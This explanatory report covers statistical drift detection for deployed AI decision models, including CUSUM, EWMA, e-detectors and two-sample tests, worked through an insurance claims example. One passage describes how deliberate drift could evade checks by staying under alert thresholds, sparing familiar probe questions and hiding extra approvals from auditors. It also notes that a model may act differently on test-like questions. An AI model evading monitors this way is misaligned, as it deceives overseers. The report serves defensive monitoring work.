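# Statistical methods for catching slow behavioral drift in deployed models

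## What slow drift is and why it is hard to see

Insurers, hospitals and public agencies use AI models to decide large numbers of cases, such as which claims to pay, which applications to pass on, and which billing code fits a hospital stay. A model is deployed when it is used on real cases. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, dates deployment from the point at which a system goes into "at least partial working operation". Organizations usually test a model before deployment, but those tests only show how it behaved at the time, on the cases the testers chose. Statistical drift detection is a family of methods for checking later whether the model still decides cases the same way.

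Drift is a lasting change in how a model decides. Random variation is temporary. For example, a model may approve more claims this week than last because this week's claims were better. Official definitions of drift are sometimes narrower. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), defines model drift as a decay in performance that arises when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. That definition covers only one of several causes, and only changes for the worse. An insurer whose model has begun to approve more claims needs to know about it even if the new decisions are better.

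A favorable classification is the outcome the affected party wants, such as an approved claim or a better-paid billing code, whether or not it is correct. The favorable rate is the share of decisions in a period that are favorable. The baseline is the period or sample that later behavior is compared with. Rao and colleagues list choosing a baseline among the unsolved problems of monitoring, and the arithmetic below shows one reason why.

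### What makes a model drift

Many organizations rent a model from a provider and reach it over the internet by name. The provider can change the model behind that name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces one such name, deepseek-chat, through ten releases in nineteen months, all documented in notes published by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Of the nine providers the paper scores, eight keep public release notes, but fewer than half document how the behavior of an existing version has changed. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them is the one in the published safety tests.

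A model's behavior can shift even when its name includes a date, which is meant to identify a single frozen version. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 by having it read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decide whether to invest and how much. The test was run 5,400 times in September 2025 and 5,400 times a year later, with byte-identical prompts. Taken together, the nine effects of gender, origin and university on the model's decisions changed between the two dates, and chance alone would produce a change at least that large only about once in 200 tries. The extra money for founders from elite universities fell from roughly €17,000 to €13,000, but it was almost exactly the same as in the second test when the test was repeated five weeks later.

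This is decent but incomplete evidence that the model changed while its name stayed the same. No single effect passed the strictest test alone, Facchini could not tell what OpenAI had altered, and two readings a year apart cannot show whether the shift came slowly or all at once. The model also agreed to invest in every founder on both occasions, so a monitor that counted approvals would have recorded 100% each time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, found dramatic changes in how OpenAI's models behaved through the same interface over a shorter period, between mid-August and early October.

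Further training is another cause. Operators train models on their own material to improve them at a specialized job, and this can also change their behavior outside that job. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and the harmful advice made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. One of the models reasons step by step before it answers, and its answers barely changed when up to three-quarters of the training material was harmful. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. A change in the model can therefore stay hidden until an operator reduces the reasoning to save time or money.

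Operators routinely change such settings, and prompts too. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its programming assistant, from high to medium. On April 16 it added a line to the assistant's system prompt asking for shorter replies. It reversed both changes after users complained. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic says that the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and that its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. The added line had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests run during the investigation showed a 3% drop on one measure.

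A change in the cases a model receives can look like drift in how it decides. Since January 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for people over 65, has required advance approval for certain procedures in six states. Private companies review the requests and are allowed to use AI to do so. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarizes a study in the medical journal JAMA that found use of the targeted services fell by about 15 to 20% relative to other states over the first six months. Refusals may account for much of that. But if doctors also stopped sending in their weakest requests, the remaining ones would deserve approval more often, and a chart of weekly approvals would show the same rise that drift could produce, even if the model had not changed.

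The Medicare program also shows why someone might deliberately steer a model's decisions toward the outcome that pays. Hanson's Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reported that the reviewing companies' pay depends on requests that do not end in a paid claim. Between January and March, the agency that runs Medicare wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. None of this is evidence that anyone steered a model, and the rules offer some protection because a clinician must review every denial and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Elsewhere the financial incentive is toward favorable decisions, as some suspect in the current dispute over AI billing tools and hospital bills.

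### One thousand claims a week

Suppose an insurer's model reviews 1,000 claims a week and approves 30% of them. Then its underlying approval rate begins to rise by 0.1 percentage points a week, so on average the model approves one more claim each week than the week before. In week 50 the rate reaches 35%.

The insurer never sees the underlying rate. It sees counts, and counts bounce around. Even with nothing changing, one week might bring 287 approvals and the next 316, because different claims came in and because many AI models can give different answers to the same input. The standard error measures the typical size of this bounce. For a rate *p* over *n* independent cases it is

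√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.30 and *n* = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.21 / 1,000) = 0.0145, or about 1.45 percentage points. The weekly approval rate will fall within one standard error of the true rate in about two weeks out of three, and within two standard errors (271 to 329 approvals) in about 95 weeks out of 100.

Comparing two weeks is noisier than looking at one, because both weekly rates have sampling error. The squares of the two standard errors add, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.00021 + 0.00021) = 0.0205, or 2.05 points. One week's drift is 0.1 points, about a twentieth of that. In a little under half of all weeks, the observed rate will be lower than the week before, even though the underlying rate keeps rising.

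| Week | Underlying favorable rate | Extra favorable decisions so far | Gap from the starting week, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 31.0% | 55 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 32.5% | 325 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 35.0% | 1,275 | 2.4 |

Suppose the insurer sets up an alert for any week whose rate exceeds the previous week's by more than two standard errors, about 4.1 points. With no drift, the alert will still raise a false alarm in about 2.3% of weeks, or once in 44. With the drift, the weekly chance of an alert rises to about 2.6%. The insurer should expect slightly more than one alert over 50 weeks in either case, so an alert would not be a good reason to suspect drift.

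Detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between a change and the alert. Lowering the alert threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. For drift this slow, no threshold on week-to-week changes keeps both the delay and the number of false alarms tolerable.

The choice of baseline matters more than the choice of threshold. Measured against the starting week, the gap grows steadily and reaches 2.4 standard errors by week 50, which is suggestive. If the baseline is instead a moving one, such as the average of the previous four weeks, the gap stays at a quarter of a point because the baseline follows the model's drift. Yet a moving baseline is a natural choice for an operator who wants to allow for seasons and new kinds of business.

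By week 50, the model has made about 16,275 favorable decisions, 1,275 more than the 15,000 it would have made at 30%. Chance variation in a 50-week total is about 102 decisions, so the excess is more than twelve times the noise, provided that 30% was the right starting rate and the mix of claims has held steady. The drift is clear in the 50-week total, even though a single week has too few decisions to show it.

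The formula also underestimates the noise because it treats claims as independent, whereas real claims often come in clumps. A single clinic sends forty similar ones, or a bad winter brings many pneumonia claims. Kaplan cites Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If the insurer's were off by as much, one week's noise would be between 2.4 and 3.6 points.

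It is easy to make the same mistake with small rates. In Kaplan's example, the rate of harmful answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. The rate more than doubles, but with 1,000 answers in each sample, that is 4 harmful answers against 9, a gap of about 1.4 standard errors. Kaplan's remedy is a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any difference that appears is noise. An insurer could similarly compare two periods in its records from before any known change.

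### Four approaches and what divides them

Change-point detection adds up small excesses in the running record of decisions until the sum is too large to attribute to chance. A distribution-shift test compares samples from two periods to check whether both could have come from the same source. Fixed probes are questions put to the model repeatedly in the same form, so changed answers cannot be due to changed cases. In an outcome audit, a trusted judge, usually a human expert, works out the right answers for a sample of decisions. The Wisconsin bulletin mentions comparison with expert review as one way for insurers to validate their models, but Rao and colleagues found that a shortage of reliable right answers is a common obstacle in practice.

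These approaches differ in whether they can distinguish a change in the model from a change in the cases. A rising rate of favorable decisions could come from a more lenient model or from stronger claims, and the rate alone can't show which (the base-rate ambiguity). Fixed probes avoid this ambiguity by using the same cases each time. An audit avoids it by checking decisions against the truth, but requires an expert to review every sampled claim.

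They also differ in how slow a drift they can catch. Every method needs enough cases to distinguish the change from noise, and not every operator has 1,000 a week. At 100 claims a week, the standard error of the weekly rate is 4.6 points, nearly as large as the whole year's drift in the example. Waiting longer helps, but the extra decisions accumulate in the meantime, as do other changes that might explain the rise.

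Deliberate drift can be harder to detect than accidental drift because it can be shaped to avoid the operator's checks. Someone who is steering the decisions and knows how the operator checks them can keep each week's rise in approvals below the alert threshold, leave the answers to familiar probe questions unchanged, and put the extra approvals where auditors seldom look. The model itself may be the actor. Kaplan warns that a model that behaves differently on questions that look like tests can defeat any measurement based on its answers.

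## Watching the running record of decisions: change-point detection

An insurer that uses a model to decide claims already has a dated record of every decision. Change-point detection needs only that record, whereas an outcome audit needs expert judgments and fixed probes need test questions. The method also covers every claim the model handles, including kinds nobody thought to test. Its main strength is that it adds up evidence too weak to notice in any one week. If the model normally approves 30% of 1,000 weekly claims, chance could easily produce 310 approvals in one week, but an average of 310 over twenty weeks is hard to attribute to chance.

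Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that operators should monitor deployed language models by reducing each interaction to a score, such as whether a person had to correct the answer, and watching the sequence of scores for a lasting change. Whether a decision was favorable is one of the simplest possible scores.

### Why a weekly test must eventually raise a false alarm

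An ordinary statistical test is designed for a single use. Suppose the insurer tests every week whether the approval rate has risen above 30%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* weeks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 93% after a year and keeps climbing toward 100%. A stricter test only postpones the problem. With a 1% chance each week, the chance of at least one false alarm is 41% in the first year and 99.5% within ten years.

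Pooling all the decisions since the start and testing the total every week does not help either. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the total will eventually stray more than any fixed number of standard errors from its expected value, even if the model never changes.

Statisticians therefore usually control the average run length, which is the average number of observations between false alarms. The week-to-week alert described earlier, with its limit of two standard errors, had an average run length of about 44 weeks. Even with an average run length of ten years, waiting times vary so widely that the insurer would have roughly a one in ten chance of a false alarm in the first year.

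*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows how to cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It also shows that, under such a cap, the detection delay typically grows without limit, with the logarithm of the time before the change. A model that changed in its fifth year of use would take longer to catch than one that changed in its first month. Controlling the average run length instead avoids this growth, and it suits an operator who plans to keep watching and is able to investigate an occasional false alarm.

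### Shewhart's chart, the weighted average and Page's running total

The oldest method is the Shewhart chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s for factory inspection. The user plots each new measurement and investigates any that falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard errors above and below the baseline. In the example, those limits are about 257 and 343 approvals a week. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a software vendor's guide, puts the average run length of such a chart at 370 observations, or about seven years of weekly data.

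A Shewhart chart is good at catching large, sudden changes. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports a proof that it gives the best possible chance of catching a change at the moment it happens. But the chart uses only the current week's count, so evidence of a small, lasting change doesn't build up. If the approval rate rises to 33%, a typical week brings 330 approvals, which is inside the limits however many similar weeks came before it.

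The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, carries evidence over from earlier weeks. Roberts proposed it in 1959. If *x* is this week's approval rate, the new average is

*z*(this week) = *λ* × *x* + (1 − *λ*) × *z*(last week)

With *λ* = 0.1, this week counts for 10% of the average, last week for 9%, the week before for 8.1%, and so on. This smoothing cuts the standard error from 1.45 percentage points to about 0.33, so the insurer can set a much tighter limit. But the average responds slowly, and ten weeks after a sudden rise it has moved only about 65% of the way to the new rate.

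E. S. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, dates from 1954. It starts from a question about each claim: how much more likely was this decision if the rate has risen than if it has not? Write *p*₀ for the baseline rate and *p*₁ for the raised rate the insurer wants to catch. The log-likelihood ratio of a decision, ℓ, is

- ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀) for an approval
- ln((1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)) for a refusal

With *p*₀ = 0.30 and *p*₁ = 0.33, an approval is 1.1 times as likely after the rise as before it, and scores +0.0953. A refusal is slightly less likely after the rise, and scores −0.0438. Taking logarithms means that the evidence from separate claims can simply be added. The CUSUM is the running total of these scores, reset to zero whenever it would turn negative:

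*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ)

The insurer raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold, *h*. While the rate stays at 30%, the scores average slightly less than zero, so the total keeps falling back. After a rise to 33%, they average slightly more than zero, and the total climbs. Without the reset, a long period at 30% would build up a large negative total, which the scores after a later rise would have to offset before they could trigger an alarm.

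The table covers five invented weeks, with scores added up weekly for simplicity. The threshold is 7.0, which the calculation further down explains.

| Week | Approvals out of 1,000 | Score for the week | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 312 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 328 | +1.83 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 335 | +2.80 | 4.63 |
| 4 | 326 | +1.55 | 6.17 |
| 5 | 333 | +2.52 | 8.70 (alarm) |

None of these weeks reaches the Shewhart limit of 343. The CUSUM crosses its threshold because four moderately high weeks came in a row.

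The break-even point is about 315 approvals, halfway between the baseline and the raised level the insurer wants to detect. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university lecture slides, gives this as the general rule for tuning a CUSUM, with the reference value set half the target shift above the baseline.

### How good the CUSUM is

Page arrived at the CUSUM by intuition, and others later proved that it was optimal. In 1971 Lorden proposed judging a method by its worst average delay, assuming that the change comes at the worst possible moment and after the least helpful earlier data. He proved that, by this standard, the CUSUM gets arbitrarily close to the best possible method as the average run length grows. In 1986 Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal for every average run length.

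Critics consider Lorden's standard too pessimistic. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential Change Detection Revisited*, replies that the milder standards assume the timing of the change doesn't depend on the data so far. That assumption often fails for AI models, for example when an operator rewrites a prompt because approvals have been running low.

The CUSUM's advantage over a well-chosen exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is modest. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) cites work by Novikov and Ergashev showing that the best EWMA takes 23% longer on average than the CUSUM to catch a shift in the mean of normally distributed data. An insurer that already runs an EWMA would gain little by replacing it with a CUSUM.

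All these proofs assume that the rate jumps once and stays there, that the claims are independent, and that the insurer knows the rates before and after the jump. Gradual rises need separate treatment, which comes later.

### Catching a sudden rise

If the insurer will accept one false alarm every ten years, or every 520,000 claims, how quickly can it detect a sudden, lasting rise from 30% to 33%?

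The answer depends on how much evidence each claim supplies after the change. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, *D*, is the average log-likelihood ratio per claim at the new rate:

*D* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln((1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀))

For a rise from 30% to 33%, *D* = 0.002105. Moustakides gives formulas for a continuous version of the problem, and they are good approximations here because each claim carries so little evidence:

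- claims between false alarms ≈ (*e*ʰ − *h* − 1) / *D*
- claims from the change to the alarm ≈ (*h* − 1 + *e*⁻ʰ) / *D*

The first formula sets the threshold. For 520,000 claims between false alarms, *e*ʰ − *h* − 1 must equal 520,000 × 0.002105, or about 1,094, which gives *h* = 7.0. The second formula then gives a delay of about 6.0 / 0.002105 = 2,850 claims, or just under 3 weeks.

A rise to 31% is much harder to catch. *D* falls to 0.0002366, about a ninth of its previous value, because the evidence per claim is roughly proportional to the square of the rise. The threshold drops to 4.86, but the delay still grows to about 16,300 claims, or 16 weeks. The model approves about 163 extra claims before the alarm, more than the roughly 86 it approves in the 3 weeks it takes to catch the larger rise.

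Textbooks often estimate the delay more simply, by dividing the logarithm of the average run length by *D*. Xie and colleagues give this as the limit that the best methods approach as false alarms become extremely rare. In the example, it gives 6 weeks for the rise to 33% and 56 weeks for the rise to 31%. These estimates are far too pessimistic because the rule amounts to setting *h* = ln(520,000) = 13.2. For the rise to 33%, that threshold would give one false alarm in about 4,750 years, but the insurer allowed one in ten years.

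By the first formula, the required threshold is close to ln(520,000 × *D*), which equals ln(520,000) + ln(*D*). The textbook rule's error comes from leaving out ln(*D*). That is harmless when the average run length is extremely long, but here ln(520,000) is 13.2, and ln(*D*) is −6.2 for the larger rise and −8.3 for the smaller one, so the omitted term cancels about half or more of the first.

These delays assume that the insurer tuned the CUSUM to the rise that happened. The next table uses the same approximation to give the delays when the insurer tuned it to a different rise, and adds a weekly Shewhart chart with only an upper limit. Every chart has the same ten years between false alarms.

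| Chart | Weeks to catch a rise to 33% | Weeks to catch a rise to 31% |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM tuned to 33% | 3 | 30 |
| CUSUM tuned to 31% | 4 | 16 |
| Weekly Shewhart chart | 5 | about 70 |

A CUSUM tuned to 33% is slow to detect the smaller rise because 310 approvals a week is below its break-even point of 315. The total still tends to fall after the change, and it crosses the threshold only after a chance run of high weekly counts. Tuning to 31% detects the larger rise one week later but the smaller one fourteen weeks sooner. An insurer that is unsure how large a rise to expect should therefore tune the chart to the smallest rise it cares about.

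Detection is also faster when the insurer knows when a change could have happened. Moustakides derived a version of the CUSUM for changes that can begin only at certain observable moments, such as earthquakes that might damage a building. For a rented model, these moments are the provider's releases. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases of deepseek-chat in nineteen months. If releases came at random at about that rate, the formulas would cut the detection delay from 3 weeks to 2 for the larger rise and from 16 weeks to 14 for the smaller. This reduction depends on the insurer seeing every release.

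### Two ways to lose the false-alarm guarantee

The figure of ten years between false alarms is sensitive to clumping in the claims. If clumping increases one week's standard error from 1.45 points to 2.4, the CUSUM tuned to 33% will raise a false alarm about every 12 weeks.

An error in the baseline causes a similar problem. If an insurer estimates its baseline from 13 weeks of claims, the estimate has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. If the true rate is 30.4% and the insurer uses 30%, the CUSUM tuned to 31% will raise a false alarm about every 16 months. The chart reacts to any lasting gap between the record and the assumed baseline, whether the gap comes from drift or from a poor estimate.

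A higher threshold would restore the ten years. Running the chart on old records, as in a null test, would show how high to set it.

### Betting that the rate has risen

Shin and colleagues developed e-detectors for cases where the operator cannot describe the unchanged data that precisely. The idea can be explained as a betting game. A bettor starts with one dollar and bets that the approval rate has risen above 30%. Each approval multiplies the bettor's wealth by 0.33 / 0.30 = 1.10, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.67 / 0.70 = 0.957. These multipliers are the likelihood ratios from the CUSUM, before taking logarithms.

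If the rate is still 30%, the average multiplier is 0.30 × 1.10 + 0.70 × 0.957 = 1, so the bettor cannot expect to make money, no matter when they stop. If the rate is lower, they can expect to lose money. If the rate has risen to 33%, the average multiplier is 1.0043 per claim, which compounds to a large gain over thousands of claims. A large gain is therefore evidence that the rate has risen.

A single bet has an obvious weakness. After ten weeks at an unchanged 30%, the bettor's dollar has typically shrunk to about a billionth of a dollar, so if the model changes in week eleven there is almost nothing left to multiply. The solution is to stake a fresh dollar on every new claim and add up the wealth from all the bets. If *M* is the total and *L* is the latest multiplier, then

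*M*ₙ = *L*ₙ × (*M*ₙ₋₁ + 1)

This is the Shiryaev-Roberts recursion, from the 1960s. The insurer raises an alarm when *M* reaches 1/*α*. If nothing has changed, the average *M* at the alarm cannot exceed the average number of dollars staked, which equals the average number of claims so far. Since *M* is at least 1/*α* at the alarm, the average run length (the average number of claims before a false alarm) is also at least 1/*α*. For one false alarm in ten years, the insurer sets the alarm at 520,000 dollars.

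The guarantee slows detection only slightly. Under the same continuous approximation, this e-detector takes about 3 weeks to catch a rise to 33%. A version tuned to 31% takes about 18 weeks to catch a rise to 31%, compared with 16 for the CUSUM.

In exchange, the insurer needs to know only a ceiling that the rate stays under while nothing is wrong, rather than the exact baseline rate. The rate can vary below that ceiling. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results varied widely between seasons. They assumed only that the team's average margin was no better than −1 point per game before any improvement, and that no game's margin exceeded 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the e-detector raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season, the team's first after LeBron James returned.

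The method also eases the tuning problem. The average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector, so the insurer can split each dollar among bets on 31%, 32%, 33% and so on. The bet closest to the truth soon dominates the total. But the insurer can't count only the best-performing bet, because choosing it in hindsight breaks the guarantee.

Clumped claims can still break the guarantee, which requires that the next claim's chance of approval never exceed 30%, given everything seen so far. If a clinic is halfway through sending forty similar, well-documented claims, the next one's chance may be far higher. The insurer could instead bet once a week on that week's approval rate, since Shin and colleagues also cover bounded quantities. Clumps within a week would then no longer break the guarantee, but a bad winter that raised the expected rate for several weeks still would.

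### Learning what to watch

One number can describe a record of approvals and refusals, but records of text or images need a more complex description, and a wrong one slows detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the CUSUM within a single answer to find where a language model starts making things up. One version assumed that 33 measurements of the model's output each followed a separate bell curve. That version took 41 tokens (words or parts of words) to raise the alarm, far more than the theoretical minimum, because the assumption did not fit the data.

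In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that chooses what to measure as data arrives. If the measure is fixed in advance, a narrow one may miss an unexpected change, while a broad one is slow to react to any particular change. The new method uses a program that estimates when and how the observations so far have changed, and creates a scoring function that should give higher scores to material from after the change. It then bets that the next observation will score high.

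To make the game fair, the program needs an estimate of how unchanged material would score. Zhou and colleagues compute it from a calibration set, a sample of observations collected before the change. The return on each bet is the new observation's score minus the calibration set's average score. The program must fix its scoring function before it receives the new observation, and it cannot use the calibration set to choose that function. Wealth then accumulates by the Shiryaev-Roberts recursion, as before.

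The false-alarm guarantee is exact only in the limit, as the calibration set grows. In simulations, a set of 30 observations was enough to keep the average run length above its target, but a set of 10 was too small when the target was 10,000 observations. This result doesn't mean 30 old claims would be enough for an insurer's chart, because 30 decisions estimate a 30% approval rate only to within about 8 percentage points, and the insurer wants to detect a change of 1 or 3 points.

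Zhou and colleagues compared four adaptive monitors. The first converts each text or image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and trains a simple classifier to separate earlier observations from later ones. The second does the same with a smaller set of features extracted from the embeddings. The third asks gpt-4.1-mini, a language model, to propose yes-or-no questions whose answers seem to be changing, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. The fourth averages the first and third.

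The researchers compared these with monitors that used a fixed measure. One tracked distance from the average of the old material, another looked for the true change, described in words beforehand, and a third looked for an unrelated change. All the monitors used 30 calibration observations, and each test was repeated 30 times for monitors that used the language model and 100 times for the others. The delay was the average number of observations from the change to the alarm, or to the end of the stream if no alarm came.

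| Stream | What changed | Fastest monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Share mentioning atmosphere rose from 52% to 88% | Questions, then the average of two |
| Bird photographs | Share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% | Average of two, then questions |
| Bird photographs | Share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95% | Average of two, then questions |
| AI scribe notes | The vendor updated the model | Average of two and embeddings |

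On the reviews, the question-based monitor was only slightly slower than one given the true direction of the change. The fixed monitor with a description of the change was surprisingly slow, which suggests that a description helps little if it translates poorly into numbers. That monitor did better on yellow bills, where it came close to the adaptive monitors based on embeddings and features. On white crowns, all four adaptive monitors had similar delays, clearly shorter than those of the fixed monitors.

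The last stream came from a real deployment, an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes for doctors to correct and sign in the rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco. The vendor updated the model on February 25, 2026, without saying exactly what changed. Zhou and colleagues built streams from 300 notes written in the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after it, and monitored the differences between each draft and the signed version. All the adaptive monitors detected the change substantially faster than the fixed ones.

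The questions also gave some idea of what the update had done. The average "yes" rate for questions about unneeded content, or about doctors removing it, fell from 79% before the change to 60% after. For questions about clinical corrections, the rate rose slightly, from 56% to 61%. Many of the rheumatologists said the new drafts were better organized and contained less unnecessary information, which fits the drop in the first group of questions. For the scribe notes, the language model cost about $14 per stream.

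This is good evidence that a monitor can learn what to watch without raising too many false alarms, but weaker evidence that it can catch slow drift in an insurer's decisions. The artificial changes were sudden and ranged from 36 to 65 percentage points, and the researchers already knew the date of the scribe update. Their alarm thresholds were also set for only hundreds of observations between false alarms, so their monitors could react to much weaker evidence than a monitor set for an insurer that wants 520,000 claims between false alarms.

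### An alarm without an explanation

The main objection to change-point detection is that an alarm shows that the record changed but not why. A run of stronger claims sets off the CUSUM just as a more lenient model does. Adjusting for the mix of cases helps, but only for differences the insurer has recorded. The lack of an alarm also proves little, because a model can start approving the wrong claims while approving the same number.

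Defenders reply that people can use an alarm to decide where to look. The last time the CUSUM was zero is an estimate of when the change began. In the five-week table, that is the end of week 1, so the insurer would check for a new model release, an edited prompt or an unfamiliar clinic around the start of week 2. Xie lists possible responses to an alarm, including an audit, human review, recalibration and suspending a feature.

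Separate charts for different kinds of claim can narrow the search further, but they are slower. Suppose the insurer splits its 1,000 weekly claims evenly among 20 charts and still wants only one false alarm in ten years overall. Each chart can then raise a false alarm only once every 200 years, which at 50 claims a week is again 520,000 claims. A rise from 30% to 33% in one kind of claim still takes about 2,850 claims to catch, but those claims take 57 weeks to arrive.

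The scribe study partly supports the defenders. The hospital's AI operations team found the monitor that asked questions more useful than the others because it suggested what to improve. But Zhou and colleagues warn that such a monitor may pick out something that merely changed at the same time as the real cause, and they recommend that experts interpret the results. Everyone in that deployment knew that the vendor had replaced the model, but an insurer with only a rising approval rate would have to test the model separately before blaming it.

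## Comparing two periods: distribution-shift tests

While a chart of the approval rate tracks one number, a distribution-shift test, which statisticians call a two-sample test, compares two sets of cases, such as 1,000 claims from last spring and 1,000 from this week. It estimates how often two samples from the same source would differ this much by chance. An insurer can run the test as soon as the claims arrive because it doesn't require knowing the correct decision on each one, which may take months to establish through appeals and expert reviews.

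Comparing whole distributions can also reveal changes that an average hides. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, study the scorecards that banks use to predict which borrowers will default. In one of their simulations, two customer characteristics shift in ways that offset each other, so the average predicted risk barely changes. An analyst who checked only that average would wrongly conclude that the customers were the same as before. Similarly, an insurer's model could approve more back operations and fewer knee operations without changing its overall approval rate.

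An insurer can compare the claims from the two periods, the scores the model gave them, or the final decisions. Comparing claims cannot reveal a change in the model, because a provider can replace the model without the claims changing. Scores and decisions change with a new model, but also with new kinds of claims, so separating the two causes takes further evidence.

### From counting categories to training a classifier

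The chi-squared test works on categories, such as types of procedure. For each category it takes the observed count, *O*, and the count expected from the baseline, *E*, and adds up the squared gaps:

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

It cannot detect a change within a category. It also ignores any order among the categories, so it gives a general shift up a severity scale no more weight than a random reshuffling of the same size.

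The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits ordered numbers, such as a model's scores. For every possible score, it finds the share of each sample at or below that score, then reports the largest gap between the two shares. With 1,000 scores in each sample, a gap of about 6 percentage points or more would arise by chance about 5% of the time. The test can detect a rise in scores that have not yet crossed the cut-off for approval. But it handles only one measurement at a time, so it misses changes in the relationship between two measurements. Tracking many measurements therefore requires many tests, and each one adds to the chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction offsets this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests, but it makes each test less sensitive.

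Banks prefer the population stability index, or PSI. The user sorts cases into categories and compares each category's share in the baseline, *p*₀, with its share now, *p*₁:

PSI = Σ (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀)

The population stability index is zero when each category has the same share of the data in both periods. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace the index's name and customary thresholds to Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. Below 0.10 the user does nothing, between 0.10 and 0.25 they investigate, and above 0.25 they consider rebuilding the model. Lewis did not connect these values to sample size or to any defined amount of change. The index becomes infinite if a category is empty in one period but not the other.

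Text and images have no natural categories, so users first convert each item into an embedding and then often compare the embeddings by maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between the two samples' averages that any function from a certain smooth family can produce. In practice the user computes it from similarities between pairs of cases. If *k* measures how similar two cases are, then

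MMD² = average *k*(old, old) + average *k*(new, new) − 2 × average *k*(old, new)

A common choice is *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / *σ*), which is 1 for identical cases and falls toward 0 as they grow apart. If both samples come from the same source, cases are about as similar across the samples as within them, and the terms roughly cancel. To judge significance, the user shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and counts how often the shuffled data give an MMD at least as large as the original. With enough data and a suitable *k*, the method can detect any difference between two distributions, but with a few hundred cases, the result depends heavily on the embedding and *σ*.

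The last test trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If it beats chance on cases it did not train on, the two periods differ. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) described this as a simple but little-explored strategy. The test has since become a standard monitoring tool, partly because users can look at the cases the classifier most confidently labeled new. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that training uses up part of the sample, which makes the classifier test a poor choice for small samples.

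### Week 50 by five measures

In the running example, the model approved 30% of 1,000 weekly claims at the start and approves 35% by week 50. Suppose the insurer has measured the 30% baseline precisely from a long earlier record, and week 50 brings exactly 350 approvals. The PSI is

0.05 × ln(0.35 / 0.30) − 0.05 × ln(0.65 / 0.70) = 0.0077 + 0.0037 = 0.0114

| Measure | Value | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
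| Chi-squared | 11.9 | Chance exceeds 3.84 in 5% of weeks |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap | 0.05 | Equals the change in the approval rate |
| PSI | 0.0114 | The customary alert level is 0.10 |
| MMD², with *k* = 1 for matching decisions and 0 otherwise | 0.005 | Equals twice the square of the change |
| Best possible classifier | 52.5% correct | Guessing gives 50% |

When the record contains only approvals and refusals, all five methods measure the same 5-point gap, and the elaborate ones have no advantage. The classifier is worse than comparing the two rates directly. If the insurer compared week 50 with a single starting week and used half the claims for training, the classifier's 52.5% accuracy would be only about 1.6 standard errors above chance, while the difference in rates would be 2.4 standard errors from zero. The newer tests are useful when the insurer has scores, claim details or text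 to compare.

The PSI measures how big a change is, while the chi-squared test measures how surprising the data would be if nothing had changed, so the two can appear to conflict, as they do in the table. By Lewis's thresholds, a PSI of 0.0114 means that nothing needs attention. Yet 35% is about 3.4 standard errors above the baseline, and chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about once in 1,800 weeks.

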